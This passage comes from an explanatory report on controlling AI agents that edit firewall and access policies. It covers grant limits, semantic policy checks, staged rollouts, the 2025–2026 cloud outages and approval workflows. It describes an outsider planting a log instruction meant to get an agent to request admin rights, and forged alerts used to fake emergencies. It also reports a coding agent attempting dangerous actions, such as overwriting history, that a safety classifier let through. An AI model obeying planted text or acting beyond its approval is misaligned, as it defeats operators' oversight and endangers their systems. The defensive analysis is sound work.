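  allow, and remove the entry after 60 minutes
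```

At 2:10 one morning, a scanner reports malware on a laptop. The agent finds that the laptop has been sending files to 203.0.113.40 and asks the gateway to block that address. The entry covers one address, which is not on the never-block list, and the agent has added three other entries in the past hour. The gateway allows the request at 2:12 and removes the entry at 3:12.

The agent then reads a log entry in which an outsider has planted an instruction to add the agent's account to network-admins. The agent sends the request, and the gateway rejects it because it allows changes only to agent-blocks. The gateway does this without asking the engineer, so the outsider has no chance to persuade a tired engineer with a plausible reason.

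At 2:40, the agent detects break-in attempts from several addresses beginning with 198.51.100 and asks to block 198.51.100.0/24. This range has 256 addresses, so it passes the size check, but the gateway escalates the request because the range includes the customs broker at 198.51.100.17. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect and the affected resource, not just the name of a familiar service. The engineer should therefore see the range, the evidence and the broker's name. If the attacks all come from the upper half of the range, the engineer could block 198.51.100.128/25 and leave the broker connected.

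Someone who took full control of the agent could still keep up to 2,560 addresses blocked, as long as there were open alerts, and could lift the agent's own blocks. The company has to decide whether it can tolerate that. The grant also doesn't let the agent close the port the malware came through, so a person still has to do that.

### Proposals from 2026

The sample grant suits one agent with one narrow job. Four publications from 2026 address agents whose tasks, tools or software change, but some include much more testing than others.

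| Proposal | What determines the agent's authority | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The current task | Guidance, with no measurements |
| Wei and Xiong | The effects that a task may have | A design with proofs, not measured in operation |
| Shajari | Evidence that still applies to the agent and its surroundings | A prototype, tested in simulated trading |
| Zhu and Wang | A share of a total that all versions of the agent divide | A prototype, tested on 32 cases and with two public agent systems |

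In OpenAI's account, a request to an agent creates a task, often in the form of a digital token. The token identifies the running agent and whoever made the request, and it can include the task's purpose and scope. The agent's software exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each meant for a specific resource and action. A company can thus refuse an action before the agent reaches the firewall. If the task needs more authority, the agent should pause and request it.

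OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. A stopped agent may have left a valid token with another service, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. Permissions can also grow through a software update, such as when a read-only connector gains write access. OpenAI would keep the new function unavailable until its owner reviews it.

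Wei and Xiong propose basing an agent's authority on the effects it may cause instead of the tools it may use. Their grant contains a set *C* of permitted effects, such as disclosing a certain report to a certain manager. Each tool has a signed *effect contract*, which lists everything a given call might cause. The system permits a call only if all of those effects are in *C*, regardless of what planted text has caused the language model to request.

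This would also solve the problem of a blocklist being put to a new use. If an administrator used agent-blocks in a rule that allows traffic, adding an entry to the list would have a different effect. An accurate, up-to-date contract would show the new effect, and the agent's grant would no longer cover the call.

Wei and Xiong prove that no effect can fall outside the grant if every contract is complete and every effect passes through a check. Both conditions are hard to meet, because companies can only estimate what an outside service might do, and a single unchecked service could cause effects outside the grant. They cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 servers that offer tools to agents over the internet, about 41% of which required no authentication.

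Shajari deals with agents whose circumstances change after a company has approved them. Suppose the freight company tests its agent on old alerts, and the supplier then replaces the language model. Shajari's system would treat the test results as valid for the old model but not applicable to the new one, and could restrict the agent to making recommendations until new tests justify more authority. The agent's authority could later expand again, but never beyond a ceiling the company has set.

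Each change in authority also gets a new version number. In Shajari's example, the system authorizes a trading order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. The agent's limit then shrinks, which starts version 42, so the gateway rejects the queued order. The prototype rejected outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker. Shajari tested only trading, and the method works only if the system detects that something relevant has changed.

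Zhu and Wang consider agents that copy or modify themselves. If an agent with a budget of 100 units makes two successors and each inherits its permissions, together they can spend 200. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, a central ledger divides the remaining budget among the successors and retires the original in the same step. Restoring an earlier version of the agent does not restore the budget it has already spent.

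Their prototype made the intended decision in all 32 test cases, allowing 14 and refusing 18. Checking each successor separately against a fixed ceiling gave the right answer in 29 cases but missed the duplicated budget. Accepting any agent whose session was still active gave the right answer in only 14, because it allowed all 18 violations. Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and these simplified alternatives, so the scores show which mistakes each rule can make, but not how often they would occur in a real company.

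They also connected the prototype to two public systems, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents can produce modified successors. In both, the prototype activated a successor and rejected requests from the replaced version. The prototype does not verify who sent a request, which a real deployment would have to do.

The freight company's agent does not rewrite itself, but the company might run several copies on a busy night. The shared counter in the sample grant prevents three copies from adding thirty entries an hour. If the copies could modify themselves, the company would also need to know which versions were still running and whether its tests applied to them.

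## Testing a change before and during rollout

The gateway in the freight company's sample grant can check a blocklist entry with arithmetic because every entry has the same kind of effect. A new firewall rule is harder to check because its effect depends on the rules above it. If the company lets an agent write or draft rules, it can try to catch bad ones by using software to work out each rule's effect before it goes live. It can then apply the rule to a small part of its traffic and watch for problems.

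### Why comparing the text is not enough

A firewall typically checks its rules in order and applies the decision of the first one that a packet matches, as Liu, Torng and Meiners explain in *Firewall Compressor*. Later rules that also match have no effect on that packet.

Suppose the freight company's firewall has two rules for incoming connections:

1. Allow any address to connect to port 443, which serves the booking site.
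2. Refuse everything else.

Someone at 198.51.100.200 is attacking the booking site, so the agent writes a rule to refuse that address. If it puts the new rule below rule 1, the attacker's traffic still matches rule 1 first and gets through. A reviewer who compares the old and new text would see the one added line they expected, "refuse 198.51.100.200", and could miss the mistake.

If the agent puts the rule at the top but writes the range 198.51.0.0/16 instead of the single address, the rule blocks the attacker along with 65,535 other addresses, including the customs broker's at 198.51.100.17. The text comparison again shows one added line. Conversely, an administrator tidying up a rule set can change a hundred lines without changing any of its decisions.

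### Computing the effect of a change

A *semantic comparison* compares the requests that two policies allow, regardless of how the policies are worded. In the comparison for the /16 rule below, *s* is the connection's source address and *p* is its destination port.

1. Write the old policy as a condition that is true for exactly the connections it allows. Here the condition *O* is "*p* = 443".
2. Do the same for the new policy. The condition *N* is "*p* = 443 and *s* is outside 198.51.0.0/16".
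3. Find what the change newly allows, which is *N* and not *O*. Nothing satisfies this, because *N* requires port 443 and "not *O*" excludes it.
4. Find what the change newly refuses, which is *O* and not *N*. This gives every connection to port 443 from inside the range.
5. Check both results against requirements that the company fixed beforehand. One might be that the customs broker can always reach port 443. The broker is among the newly refused, so the change fails.

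In a longer rule set, rule *i* decides a connection only if its condition *m*ᵢ is true and the conditions of all the rules above it are false, written *m*ᵢ ∧ ¬(*m*₁ ∨ … ∨ *m*ᵢ₋₁). The policy allows a connection if an "allow" rule decides it, so the software joins the expressions for all the "allow" rules with "or".

The three versions of the agent's rule look alike as text but give different results:

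| New rule | Newly allowed | Newly refused on port 443 | Broker can connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one address, below rule 1 | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| Refuse the /16 range, above rule 1 | Nothing | 65,536 addresses | No |
| Refuse one address, above rule 1 | Nothing | 1 address | Yes |

The first row reveals the misplaced rule. A rule that is meant to stop an attack but blocks nothing that wasn't already blocked is almost certainly a mistake.

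A comparison tool passes the conditions to a *solver*, a program that either finds values that make a condition true or proves that none exist. Any values it finds describe a *counterexample*, a specific request that the two policies treat differently. The tool can't try every connection, because two 32-bit addresses, two 16-bit port numbers and an 8-bit protocol number alone allow 2¹⁰⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10³¹. Ordinary testing tries specific requests, so it can miss any that the tester didn't think of.

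Liu's *Firewall policy change-impact analysis* names policy changes as a major cause of firewall errors and presents algorithms that compute the exact impact of a proposed change to a firewall policy. Other tools apply the idea more widely. Batfish, an open-source program, can compare how two versions of a router's or firewall's filter treat the same traffic. AWS's CheckNoNewAccess, a check for cloud access policies, fails an updated policy if it might allow something that the existing one does not. An organization needs this kind of check to enforce a limit on the direction of changes, because a change that grants no new access by definition does not loosen the policy.

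Much of the recent research uses Cedar, an open-source language for access policies that AWS created. A Cedar policy consists of *permit* and *forbid* rules, and it allows a request if at least one permit applies and no forbid does. The order of the rules makes no difference, so nobody can misplace a rule as the agent did. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cedar's symbolic compiler translates policies into logical formulas. The compiler can then determine whether one policy allows everything another does, and return a counterexample if not.

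Cedar is deliberately too simple to express every possible computation, so a solver can answer these questions exactly. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer every safety question, but their proof concerns where a series of future changes could lead, while a semantic comparison covers one change. Such a comparison would not flag either of the two rules that together let a warehouse clerk become a network administrator.

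Requirements for a whole policy can take three forms, which Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, call ceilings, floors and liveness checks. A *ceiling* is the most that a policy may allow, and a *floor* is the least that it must allow. A *liveness* check requires the policy to allow at least one request of a certain kind, so that some task remains possible. Vatsa and colleagues write floors and ceilings as separate small Cedar policies, and the compiler compares the real policy with each one.

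The comparison is fast enough to run before every change, at least for policies of moderate size. On 221 test tasks, the faster of two models that Vatsa and colleagues used averaged 8.93 seconds per task. In that time, the model wrote a policy and Cedar's tools checked it about two and a half times, so each round of checks took less than four seconds on average. A policy for conference software had to pass 79 checks.

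Comparing rules misses changes in policy data, such as a new member of finance-admins. To catch these, the software has to hold the policy *P* fixed and compare the decisions under the old and new data, *f*(*P*, *D*, *r*) and *f*(*P*, *D′*, *r*).

### How accurately language models write policies

Language models now almost always write valid policy code, but the code often does the wrong thing. Zhou and colleagues gave models 375 written requirements, each with a *schema* that lists the kinds of users, actions and resources involved. For each requirement, the models had one attempt to write a Cedar policy, without help from a checker. A policy counted as correct only if it passed every floor, ceiling and liveness check for its requirement.

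| Model | Valid Cedar | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model | 45.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on verified policies | 99.2% | 46.9% |

The wrong policies were often nearly correct. Averaged over the requirements, GPT-6 Astra passed 71% of the individual checks and Claude Opus 5 passed 73%. But a policy with only one wrong condition may still give access to the wrong person.

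A typical mistake is to write an exception that waives too much. One requirement lets finance managers pay invoices only during business hours. Each invoice also needs approval, unless the request comes from the company's own network. If *B* stands for business hours, *A* for an approved invoice and *C* for the company network, the correct condition is *B* ∧ (*A* ∨ *C*). Someone could easily write the exception as a separate permit, which gives (*B* ∧ *A*) ∨ *C* and lets a manager on the company network issue payments at midnight. Both versions are valid Cedar and read naturally, so a reviewer might well miss the difference, but a ceiling check finds it at once.

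These scores may be somewhat too low. Zhou and colleagues generated the checks automatically with the AutoCedar system and reviewed only samples to confirm that the checks matched the written requirements. A model that interpreted an ambiguous requirement in a different but reasonable way would have failed. The trained model also learned from checks AutoCedar had produced, so part of its advantage may come from learning to interpret requirements as AutoCedar does.

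In a different test, Vatsa and colleagues gave another OpenAI model, GPT-6-Luna, 200 requirements for which they had independently compiled reference policies. When the model wrote the policies directly, 132 of them (66%) allowed exactly the same requests as the reference. An exact match is a strict standard, so the higher score probably comes from clearer requirements, which Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge are more explicit than real requirements documents.

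Requirements from real documents were harder. Vatsa and colleagues took requests from the requirements for a course registration system, a conference system and a medical records system, and had GPT-6-Luna write both the schema and the policy. Of the 253 requests the schema could express, the policy decided 109 correctly. Most of the errors came from the medical system, where the model had written a schema with generic resources and broad actions, so the policy could not make finer distinctions.

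A checker helps a model considerably if it reports what went wrong. Zhou and colleagues showed a partly trained Qwen model the checks it had failed, with counterexamples, and let it try again. Its success rate rose from 43% to 64%. When they told it only that it had failed, the rate rose by 2 percentage points. AutoCedar gives the model this kind of feedback in a loop, including whether to tighten or loosen the policy and any counterexample, until the policy passes or the model reaches the attempt limit, which is 20 by default. With this loop and a reviewed set of requirements, GPT-6-Luna matched 178 of the 200 reference policies.

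Training on a single organization's rules may help even more. Zhou and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on 1,024 cases from one invented organization with a fixed schema and six possible actions. The trained model got 243 of 256 new combinations of rules right (95%), up from about 8% before this training. A company with stable systems might do better with a small specialized model than with a general one, though it would need about a thousand verified examples to train it.

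Research on firewalls and cloud access suggests a similar conclusion, although the tests differ too much to compare directly. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) describes a prototype in which language models turn a request into a structured description and an ordinary compiler turns that into commands for a Palo Alto firewall. The prototype passed a test only if its description and commands matched the reference exactly. Most remaining failures came from subtle ambiguities in the requests or from unusual firewall syntax. This division of work seems sensible because it confines the model's mistakes to the structured description, which software can check easily. However, the tests used synthetic networks, and requiring an exact text match would also reject a differently worded rule with the same effect.

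For cloud policies, *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) found that models explain existing policies fluently and consistently but are much less reliable at saying how a policy treats a particular request. An agent's clear explanation of its own change is therefore weak evidence that the change is right. Vatsa and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning models reconstructed policies with the same meaning as the originals 93.7% of the time, compared with 45.8% for models without reasoning. However, reconstructing an existing policy is easier than deciding what an incomplete request means.

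Intrusion-detection rules, which determine what traffic raises an alert, cause similar problems. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b write such rules from 1,296 recordings of malware traffic. With the simplest prompt, 86% of the rules were valid and 81% triggered. On average, fewer than half of the traffic flows that the system classified as malicious were malicious. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), rules written by DeepSeek-R1 70B needed an average of 0.76 corrections before a checker accepted their syntax. The average was 1.78 among rules that needed any, which implies that about 43% needed at least one.

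### What a check cannot prove

A check can prove that a change grants no new access because the solver can examine the old and new policies completely. The policies don't state the purpose of the change, so the check can't show whether the change achieves it. For example, the agent's misplaced block passes a "no new access" check but leaves the attacker connected. A policy that denies all access passes every ceiling, or limit on what may be allowed. Floors, which specify the access that must remain, rule out such a policy, but somebody has to decide what to include in them.

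That decision can also be wrong. In AutoCedar's test, 197 of 200 policies passed all of the system's own checks, but 19 of those 197 did not match the reference. In all 19 cases, the solver correctly proved that the policy met the checks, but the checks were wrong. Sixteen had a floor that required the policy to allow something the reference denies, two had a ceiling that excluded something the reference allows, and one had both errors.

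In one of Vatsa and colleagues' examples, a musician wants her band members to be able to download her new album. One version of the policy gives each user a role and allows anyone whose role is "band member", which would also let in members of every other band on the service. The correct version checks whether the user belongs to the band that made the album. If a reviewer accepts the first version when approving the schema, no later check will reveal the mistake, because all of them use the same vocabulary.

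AutoCedar tries to prevent this by asking a reviewer, either a person or another language model, to approve small requirements one at a time, each written in plain English beside its source sentence. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) combines a strict checker for syntax and contradictions with a second critic that judges whether the policy reflects the spirit of the instructions. Both methods may catch misreadings, but neither is as certain as the solver. If the critic is a language model, it may also misread a sentence in the same way as the model that wrote the policy.

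Some requirements depend on facts that aren't in any document. A solver can prove that a rule refuses 198.51.100.200, but someone still has to establish that the attacker is using that address. An agent also must not be able to edit the requirements, because it could then make its /16 rule pass by deleting the broker's floor.

The solver's result also depends on the firewall carrying out the policy as written. Software can crash when it reads a logically valid rule, which is one reason to release a tested change gradually.

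### Releasing a change in stages

In a *staged rollout*, an operator applies a change to a small share of its machines or users first and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, had released its software this way for years. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a new version goes first to the company's employees, then to some free users, then to a growing share of customers.

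Each team decides beforehand which *health signals* show that a release has succeeded or failed. A common signal is the share of requests that end in a server error. The team also decides how long to wait between stages and what should happen if a stage fails. Software then carries out the plan and checks the signals at every step. If they get worse, it restores the previous version without waiting for a person. Some teams set stricter error limits, accepting that they will sometimes reverse a harmless release.

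A staged rollout can reduce the amount of traffic exposed to a fault. If stage *i* exposes a share *w*ᵢ of traffic for *t*ᵢ minutes, the total exposure is the sum of *w*ᵢ*t*ᵢ, measured in minutes of full traffic. A fault that affects all traffic for 25 minutes has an exposure of 25 minutes. If the first stage covers 1% of traffic and the operator takes the same 25 minutes to react, the exposure is 0.25 minutes.

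A company with a single firewall can't start with 1% of its firewalls, but it can first set the rule to log matching connections without blocking them. A day of logs would show whether the agent's /16 rule matched only the attacker or also the broker and several hundred customers. The company could also apply the rule to one department first, or have a timer restore the old rules after ten minutes unless a test connection succeeds. The timer would let the security team back in if the new rule locked them out.

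Rolling back a policy needs more care than rolling back ordinary software, because several changes may be in progress at once. Suppose the company saves its firewall configuration at 2:00, the agent blocks an attacker at 2:12, and another change starts causing errors at 2:15. Restoring the saved copy would also remove the block. It is safer to reverse only the faulty change and then rerun the semantic comparison, since undoing a change that restricted access loosens it.

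### Outages at Google Cloud and Cloudflare in 2025

Google and Cloudflare both released software in stages in 2025, but they also had systems that sent policies or settings to every machine within seconds or minutes. Faults in that kind of data caused three large outages. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), described one in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, and Cloudflare (2025) reported on another that began on December 5. Willison (2025) quotes the main part of Google's report on the third.

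| | Google Cloud, June 12 | Cloudflare, November 18 | Cloudflare, December 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | A policy with blank fields | A database permission that altered an automatically generated file | The setting for an internal tool that tests firewall rules |
| How it spread | Worldwide within seconds | To all machines, with a new file every five minutes | To all servers within seconds |
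| Duration | About two hours in most regions, up to seven in total | About three hours for most traffic, nearly six for all services | 25 minutes |
| Repair | Bypassed the check that was failing | Put back an older file and restarted the proxy | Reversed the change |

Google's outage began in Service Control, which authorizes requests to Google's programming interfaces and enforces limits on their use. Cyber Security News reports that on May 29, engineers released new code for checking those limits, region by region. Nothing failed during the rollout because the faulty part of the code ran only when it processed a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet.

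Two weeks later, a new policy with blank fields was added. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* relays Google's first analysis, which attributed the outage to an invalid automated update. The code tried to use a value missing from the policy, and Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. Google had rolled out the code in stages, but not the policy data that triggered the crash. It also had not put the code behind a *feature flag*, a switch that would have let engineers turn it on gradually, starting with internal projects. According to Google, a flag would have exposed the problem before customers were affected.

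Cloudflare's November outage started with an attempt to improve security. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed permissions in a database so that users could see information about tables they already had implicit access to. A program that read this information every five minutes to build a file for Cloudflare's bot detection began receiving duplicate entries, and the file doubled in size. The software that handles customers' traffic had room for 200 entries and normally used about 60. It crashed when it received more than 200.

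The database change did go out gradually, and this made the fault harder to find. Only some of the database's machines had the new permissions at first, so a bad file followed a good one and the network repeatedly failed and recovered. Staff suspected an attack. Cloudflare had staged the change at its source, but the resulting file went everywhere at once. (In *Code Orange*, Cloudflare puts the outage at about two hours and ten minutes, but Prince's timeline has most traffic failing from about 11:20 until 14:30.)

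A semantic comparison probably would not have prevented this outage. It might have listed the table information that would become visible to users, but a reviewer would have approved the change because its purpose was to show that information. The outage came from another program's assumption about how many rows it would get back.

On December 5, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Its engineers began increasing in stages how much of each request the firewall could examine, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Because customers didn't depend on the tool, the engineers switched it off, using a separate system that didn't roll out changes in stages.

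The switch was a *killswitch*, which quickly disables a rule that is causing problems. Cloudflare had used it many times, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The old version of its traffic software skipped that rule and then tried to read the rule's result, which did not exist. Every affected website returned an error, and these sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident within three minutes, and they reversed the change 21 minutes later. By the measure above, the outage was equivalent to losing all traffic for about seven minutes.

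Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends killswitches but notes that every safety feature adds complexity, which can create new ways to fail. Testing an emergency control on each kind of rule would reduce this risk. Cloudflare's engineers had a slow, careful way to make changes and a fast one, and they chose the fast one for a change that looked harmless. An AI agent with access to both might do the same every day, so a company should give it access only to the slow one.

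### Whether Cloudflare completed its repairs

On December 19, 2025, Cloudflare promised that by the end of March 2026 it would release configuration changes to all its production systems in stages. While this work was under way, part of it caused another outage.

Customers regularly asked Cloudflare to stop handling blocks of internet addresses that they owned, and staff removed these blocks by hand. To make this safer, engineers wrote a program to regularly find and delete blocks waiting for removal. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the program's query left the value of one setting empty, so the server returned every customer's blocks and the program started deleting all of them.

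The program removed about 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. It worked through the list gradually, which spared the remaining customers, but no health signal halted it. Earlier tests had covered the steps a customer would take but not a program acting on its own. Some customers could restore their addresses themselves. Reversing the change was not enough for about 300 blocks that had also lost their settings, and engineers did not finish restoring these until 23:03, just over five hours after the deletions began.

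Tuber and Trumic announced a *circuit breaker* that would stop changes if they happened too quickly or affected too much. It resembles the rate limit in the freight company's sample grant, but it monitors the total effect on the network, whichever program causes it. A company that lets an agent change policy could use both, because an agent may stay within its own limit while triggering another program that has none.

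Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on May 1, declared the work finished, about a month after the deadline. The company had built a system called Snapstone, which packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors its effects and automatically reverses it if they are bad. It can handle the kinds of file and setting that failed in November and December, respectively. Cloudflare says these measures would have avoided both outages, which seems likely given how each one spread. But it also says configuration changes go out gradually "in most cases", so some can still reach the whole network at once.

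Cloudflare also changed its software so that, when it receives a bad file, it keeps using the last good version if it can. The company calls this *failing stale*. If there is no good version, each product either *fails open*, letting traffic through without the check, or *fails closed*, refusing it. Failing open is reasonable for bot detection, because the worst result is some unwanted traffic. For a firewall in front of a payroll server, it would let intruders through. Operators should choose based on whether availability or protection matters more to them, rather than leave the choice to whatever the programmer happened to write.

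Cloudflare's repairs also included emergency access. In November, many customers could not log in to its control panel because the login page depended on a service that had failed. Cloudflare's own security systems also kept staff from the tools they needed. The company has since created backup access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 people. The freight company would need similar backup access if its agent locked out the security team.

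### What staging misses

Staging works best on faults that appear quickly and produce errors. Google's code passed through every region without trouble because nothing triggered the fault, and a longer wait between regions would have helped only if it had lasted two weeks. A rule that blocks the freight company's customs broker could pass in the same way. If the broker connects once in a 30-day month at a random time, a one-hour stage has a 1 in 720 chance of including the connection. The semantic comparison finds this fault immediately if someone has listed the broker in the requirements.

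The first stage may also leave out the users whom the change would harm. December's fault affected only websites that used both the old traffic software and a particular set of firewall rules. If Cloudflare had begun with sites on the new software, the change would have looked safe. An operator can reduce this risk by including every important combination of software and settings in the first stage, but it has to know which combinations matter.

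Some faults produce no server errors. In November, Cloudflare's new traffic software crashed, but the old version kept running and gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots turned away many real visitors, and a monitor that counted server errors on the old version would not have detected the problem.

Security holes are the hardest case because the health signals can improve when one opens. If an agent accidentally writes a rule that admits everyone to the payroll server, fewer people are denied access and fewer call the help desk. An automatic system that checked only errors and complaints would extend the rule to the next stage. An attacker might not find the opening until weeks after the rollout ended.

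Attackers can also exploit health signals. Suppose an agent blocks a hostile network, and the rollout software will reverse the block if errors rise. An attacker with other machines could flood the site with faulty requests until the software removes the block. When a change tightens the rules during an attack, alerting a person may be better than rolling back automatically, unless the change has blocked someone on the never-block list.

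Staging a rollout delays protection. A rollout with four stages and a 15-minute wait between them reaches the last machines after 45 minutes, and some intruders need less than one minute to spread. Cloudflare sent out its bot-detection file every few minutes because attackers change tactics quickly, though it later concluded that nearly instant changes are rarely necessary. A company could check the size and format of small, familiar changes, such as single-address blocks, then send them everywhere at once and stage the rest. But November's file was also a routine update, so the format check matters even for familiar changes. Cloudflare now plans to inspect files from its own systems as strictly as those from customers.

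During a rollout, a company needs a way to detect when access has become too broad. It could run a program outside its network that keeps attempting connections the policy should refuse, such as one from an unknown address to the payroll server. If any attempt succeeds after a new stage begins, the rollout stops and the old rule is restored. The program tests only the connections on its list, but because it tests the running firewall, it can expose bugs that the solver's model leaves out.

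## Who approves a change, and how fast

A program that repeatedly tries forbidden connections can detect a rule that allows too much access, but it can't determine whether the company should have the rule. Someone has to judge that, usually before the change takes effect. The judgment adds little protection if it comes from the same person or program that proposed the change.

### Separation of duties

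Accountants divided work for this reason long before companies had computers. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, who worked at an accounting firm, published a comparison of commercial and military computer security. They argued that businesses care more about preventing false or altered records than about secrecy. One of the main protections they described was *separation of duty*, which divides an operation into parts and requires a different person to do each. When a company buys goods, for example, one employee authorizes the order, another records the delivery, another records the invoice and another authorizes payment. A clerk who invents a supplier then needs accomplices to get it paid.

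Clark and Wilson applied the same idea to software. Someone who writes or certifies a procedure for changing a company's records should not be able to run it on the live records. By that standard, an agent that can edit a playbook should not also be able to start it.

Separation can be static or dynamic. Under *static* separation, people who may propose changes may never approve them. If the freight company has three network engineers and makes one of them the approver, approvals stop when that engineer is ill. Under *dynamic* separation, all three may propose and approve, but nobody may do both for the same change. This suits a small team better, but the software has to record who proposed each change, including who asked the agent for it if the request came from the agent. If an engineer asks the agent for a new rule and then approves the agent's draft, one person has made both decisions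 even though the record shows two accounts.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, sorts changes into three categories. Metro State University's *Change Enablement*, a summary of ITIL's fourth version, describes how each category is authorized.

| Category | When someone authorizes it | Example at the freight company |
|---|---|---|
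| Standard | In advance, for every change that follows a documented procedure | Blocking one address for an hour |
| Normal | Before each change, after an assessment that depends on the risk | Writing a rule that closes a port |
| Emergency | As fast as the incident requires | Closing the port while an intruder is using it |

According to Metro State, ITIL 4 encourages organizations to spread out authority to approve changes, for example through peer review or automated testing, so that work doesn't slow down. A normal change does not always need a committee's approval, though a board may still advise on changes with a large impact.

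The freight company's sample grant is in effect a standard change, except that the agent chooses its own steps instead of following written ones. The company can't approve unknown steps in advance, but it can approve a limited set of results, such as at most ten blocks an hour on one list.

Emergency changes are easier to abuse than ordinary ones. Boston University's *Engineering IT Change Management* lets staff document an emergency change after making it, and accepts implicit as well as direct approval. It also has an "urgent" category for changes that cannot wait out the usual notice period but still go to a manager or an emergency board. These rules assume that the person declaring the emergency is an employee who will have to explain it later. If an agent could declare one, an attacker might get a change past review just by planting a log entry that describes an attack.

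The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies therefore want the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, to decide when human approval is needed. That decision shouldn't rest on an alert alone either, since an outsider can trigger one with forged packets. The freight company could require the on-call engineer to declare the emergency, which takes one phone call and covers every change in that incident.

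Even among experienced staff, haste causes damage that a later review can't prevent, as in Cloudflare's outage of December 5, 2025.

### What NIST's controls require

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies and many of their suppliers follow. Its controls CM-3 and CM-5 deal with changes. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* reproduces the current wording of the controls and marks which ones apply to each class of cloud service sold to the government. Class D services must meet the most controls and class B the fewest.

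CM-3 applies to classes C and D. An organization must decide which types of change it controls, review each proposed change of those types with explicit attention to security and privacy, and record the decision and keep the record. NIST's explanation, included in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, extends the control to unscheduled changes, so it covers emergencies too. The weak point is that the organization chooses which types count. A company could control changes to firewall rules but not to the lists those rules consult, and still appear to satisfy the wording while its agent blocked whole networks by editing those lists.

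For class D only, an addition to CM-3 requires software to prevent a change until the designated approvals arrive and to flag proposals that have waited too long. Read strictly, this forbids an agent from blocking an address before getting approval. A company could reply that it approved the procedure in advance, as with any standard change, and the wording doesn't clearly exclude that reading.

CM-5 applies to all three classes and requires an organization to define and enforce who may make changes. In its explanation, NIST would let only "qualified and authorized individuals" initiate changes, which leaves it unclear whether an AI agent may do so. An addition to CM-5, *dual authorization*, requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change. Both must be able to tell whether the change correctly implements what the organization approved, and both are accountable for it. NIST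 suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

None of FedRAMP's three classes requires dual authorization, in which two people must approve a change. A company that requires it for firewall changes is therefore stricter than the US government is with its most tightly regulated cloud suppliers. An AI model would also be hard to count as one of the two people, since it cannot be accountable in the way an employee can.

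### Tying an approval to one change

Suppose an engineer approves "close the port the malware came through". The agent then has to turn this into a firewall rule, and could close the wrong port or close the right one on every server. An approval protects the company only if it covers the exact change that the firewall will apply. Software can ensure this as follows:

1. The agent submits the complete text of the change, along with the version number of the policy it wrote the change for.
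2. The gateway computes a *hash* of the text, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly differ if anyone altered a single character.
3. A reviewer sees the change and the results of a semantic comparison.
4. The reviewer signs a record that contains the hash, the policy version and an expiry time.
5. Before applying the change, the gateway recomputes the hash, confirms that the policy version is still current and the approval has not expired, and checks that the reviewer did not propose the change. It then marks the approval as used, so that nobody can use it again.

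The policy version matters because the same rule can have a different effect after other rules change. If the engineer approves the agent's block and a colleague then moves a broad "allow" rule to the top of the list, the block may do nothing, but the check in the fifth step would catch this.

On a busy firewall, however, a strict version check could cancel every approval before anyone used it, because each small edit creates a new version. The gateway could instead repeat the semantic comparison and keep the approval if the effect is the same. It would also have to check policy data such as group membership, because an engineer who approves a rule for the group "suppliers" approves access for its current members, and someone may add a new member before the rule takes effect.

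Even if the policy stays the same, the alert may turn out to be false, or the provider may give the attacker's address to someone else. A short expiry time handles most such cases without anyone having to foresee them. OpenAI likewise prefers time-limited grants to a lasting expansion of an agent's authority, and would reassess the whole task after an agent crosses a boundary with approval.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend cryptographic signatures for authorized commands. They also describe a hypothetical support agent that relies on stored authorization decisions. After an attacker compromises one of its components, the agent can still use sensitive account functions because nothing checks each new request.

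Software can easily misjudge what an approval covers, as Anthropic found with its coding agent, Claude Code. In the agent's *auto mode*, a second AI model, called a *classifier*, decides whether most risky actions are safe enough to go ahead. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the complete system let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated an earlier remark as consent. For instance, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier accepted this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Comparing hashes avoids this mistake because it requires no interpretation.

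### How carefully people review

All of this helps only if the reviewer pays attention. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it, and a long series of harmless requests probably makes this tendency worse.

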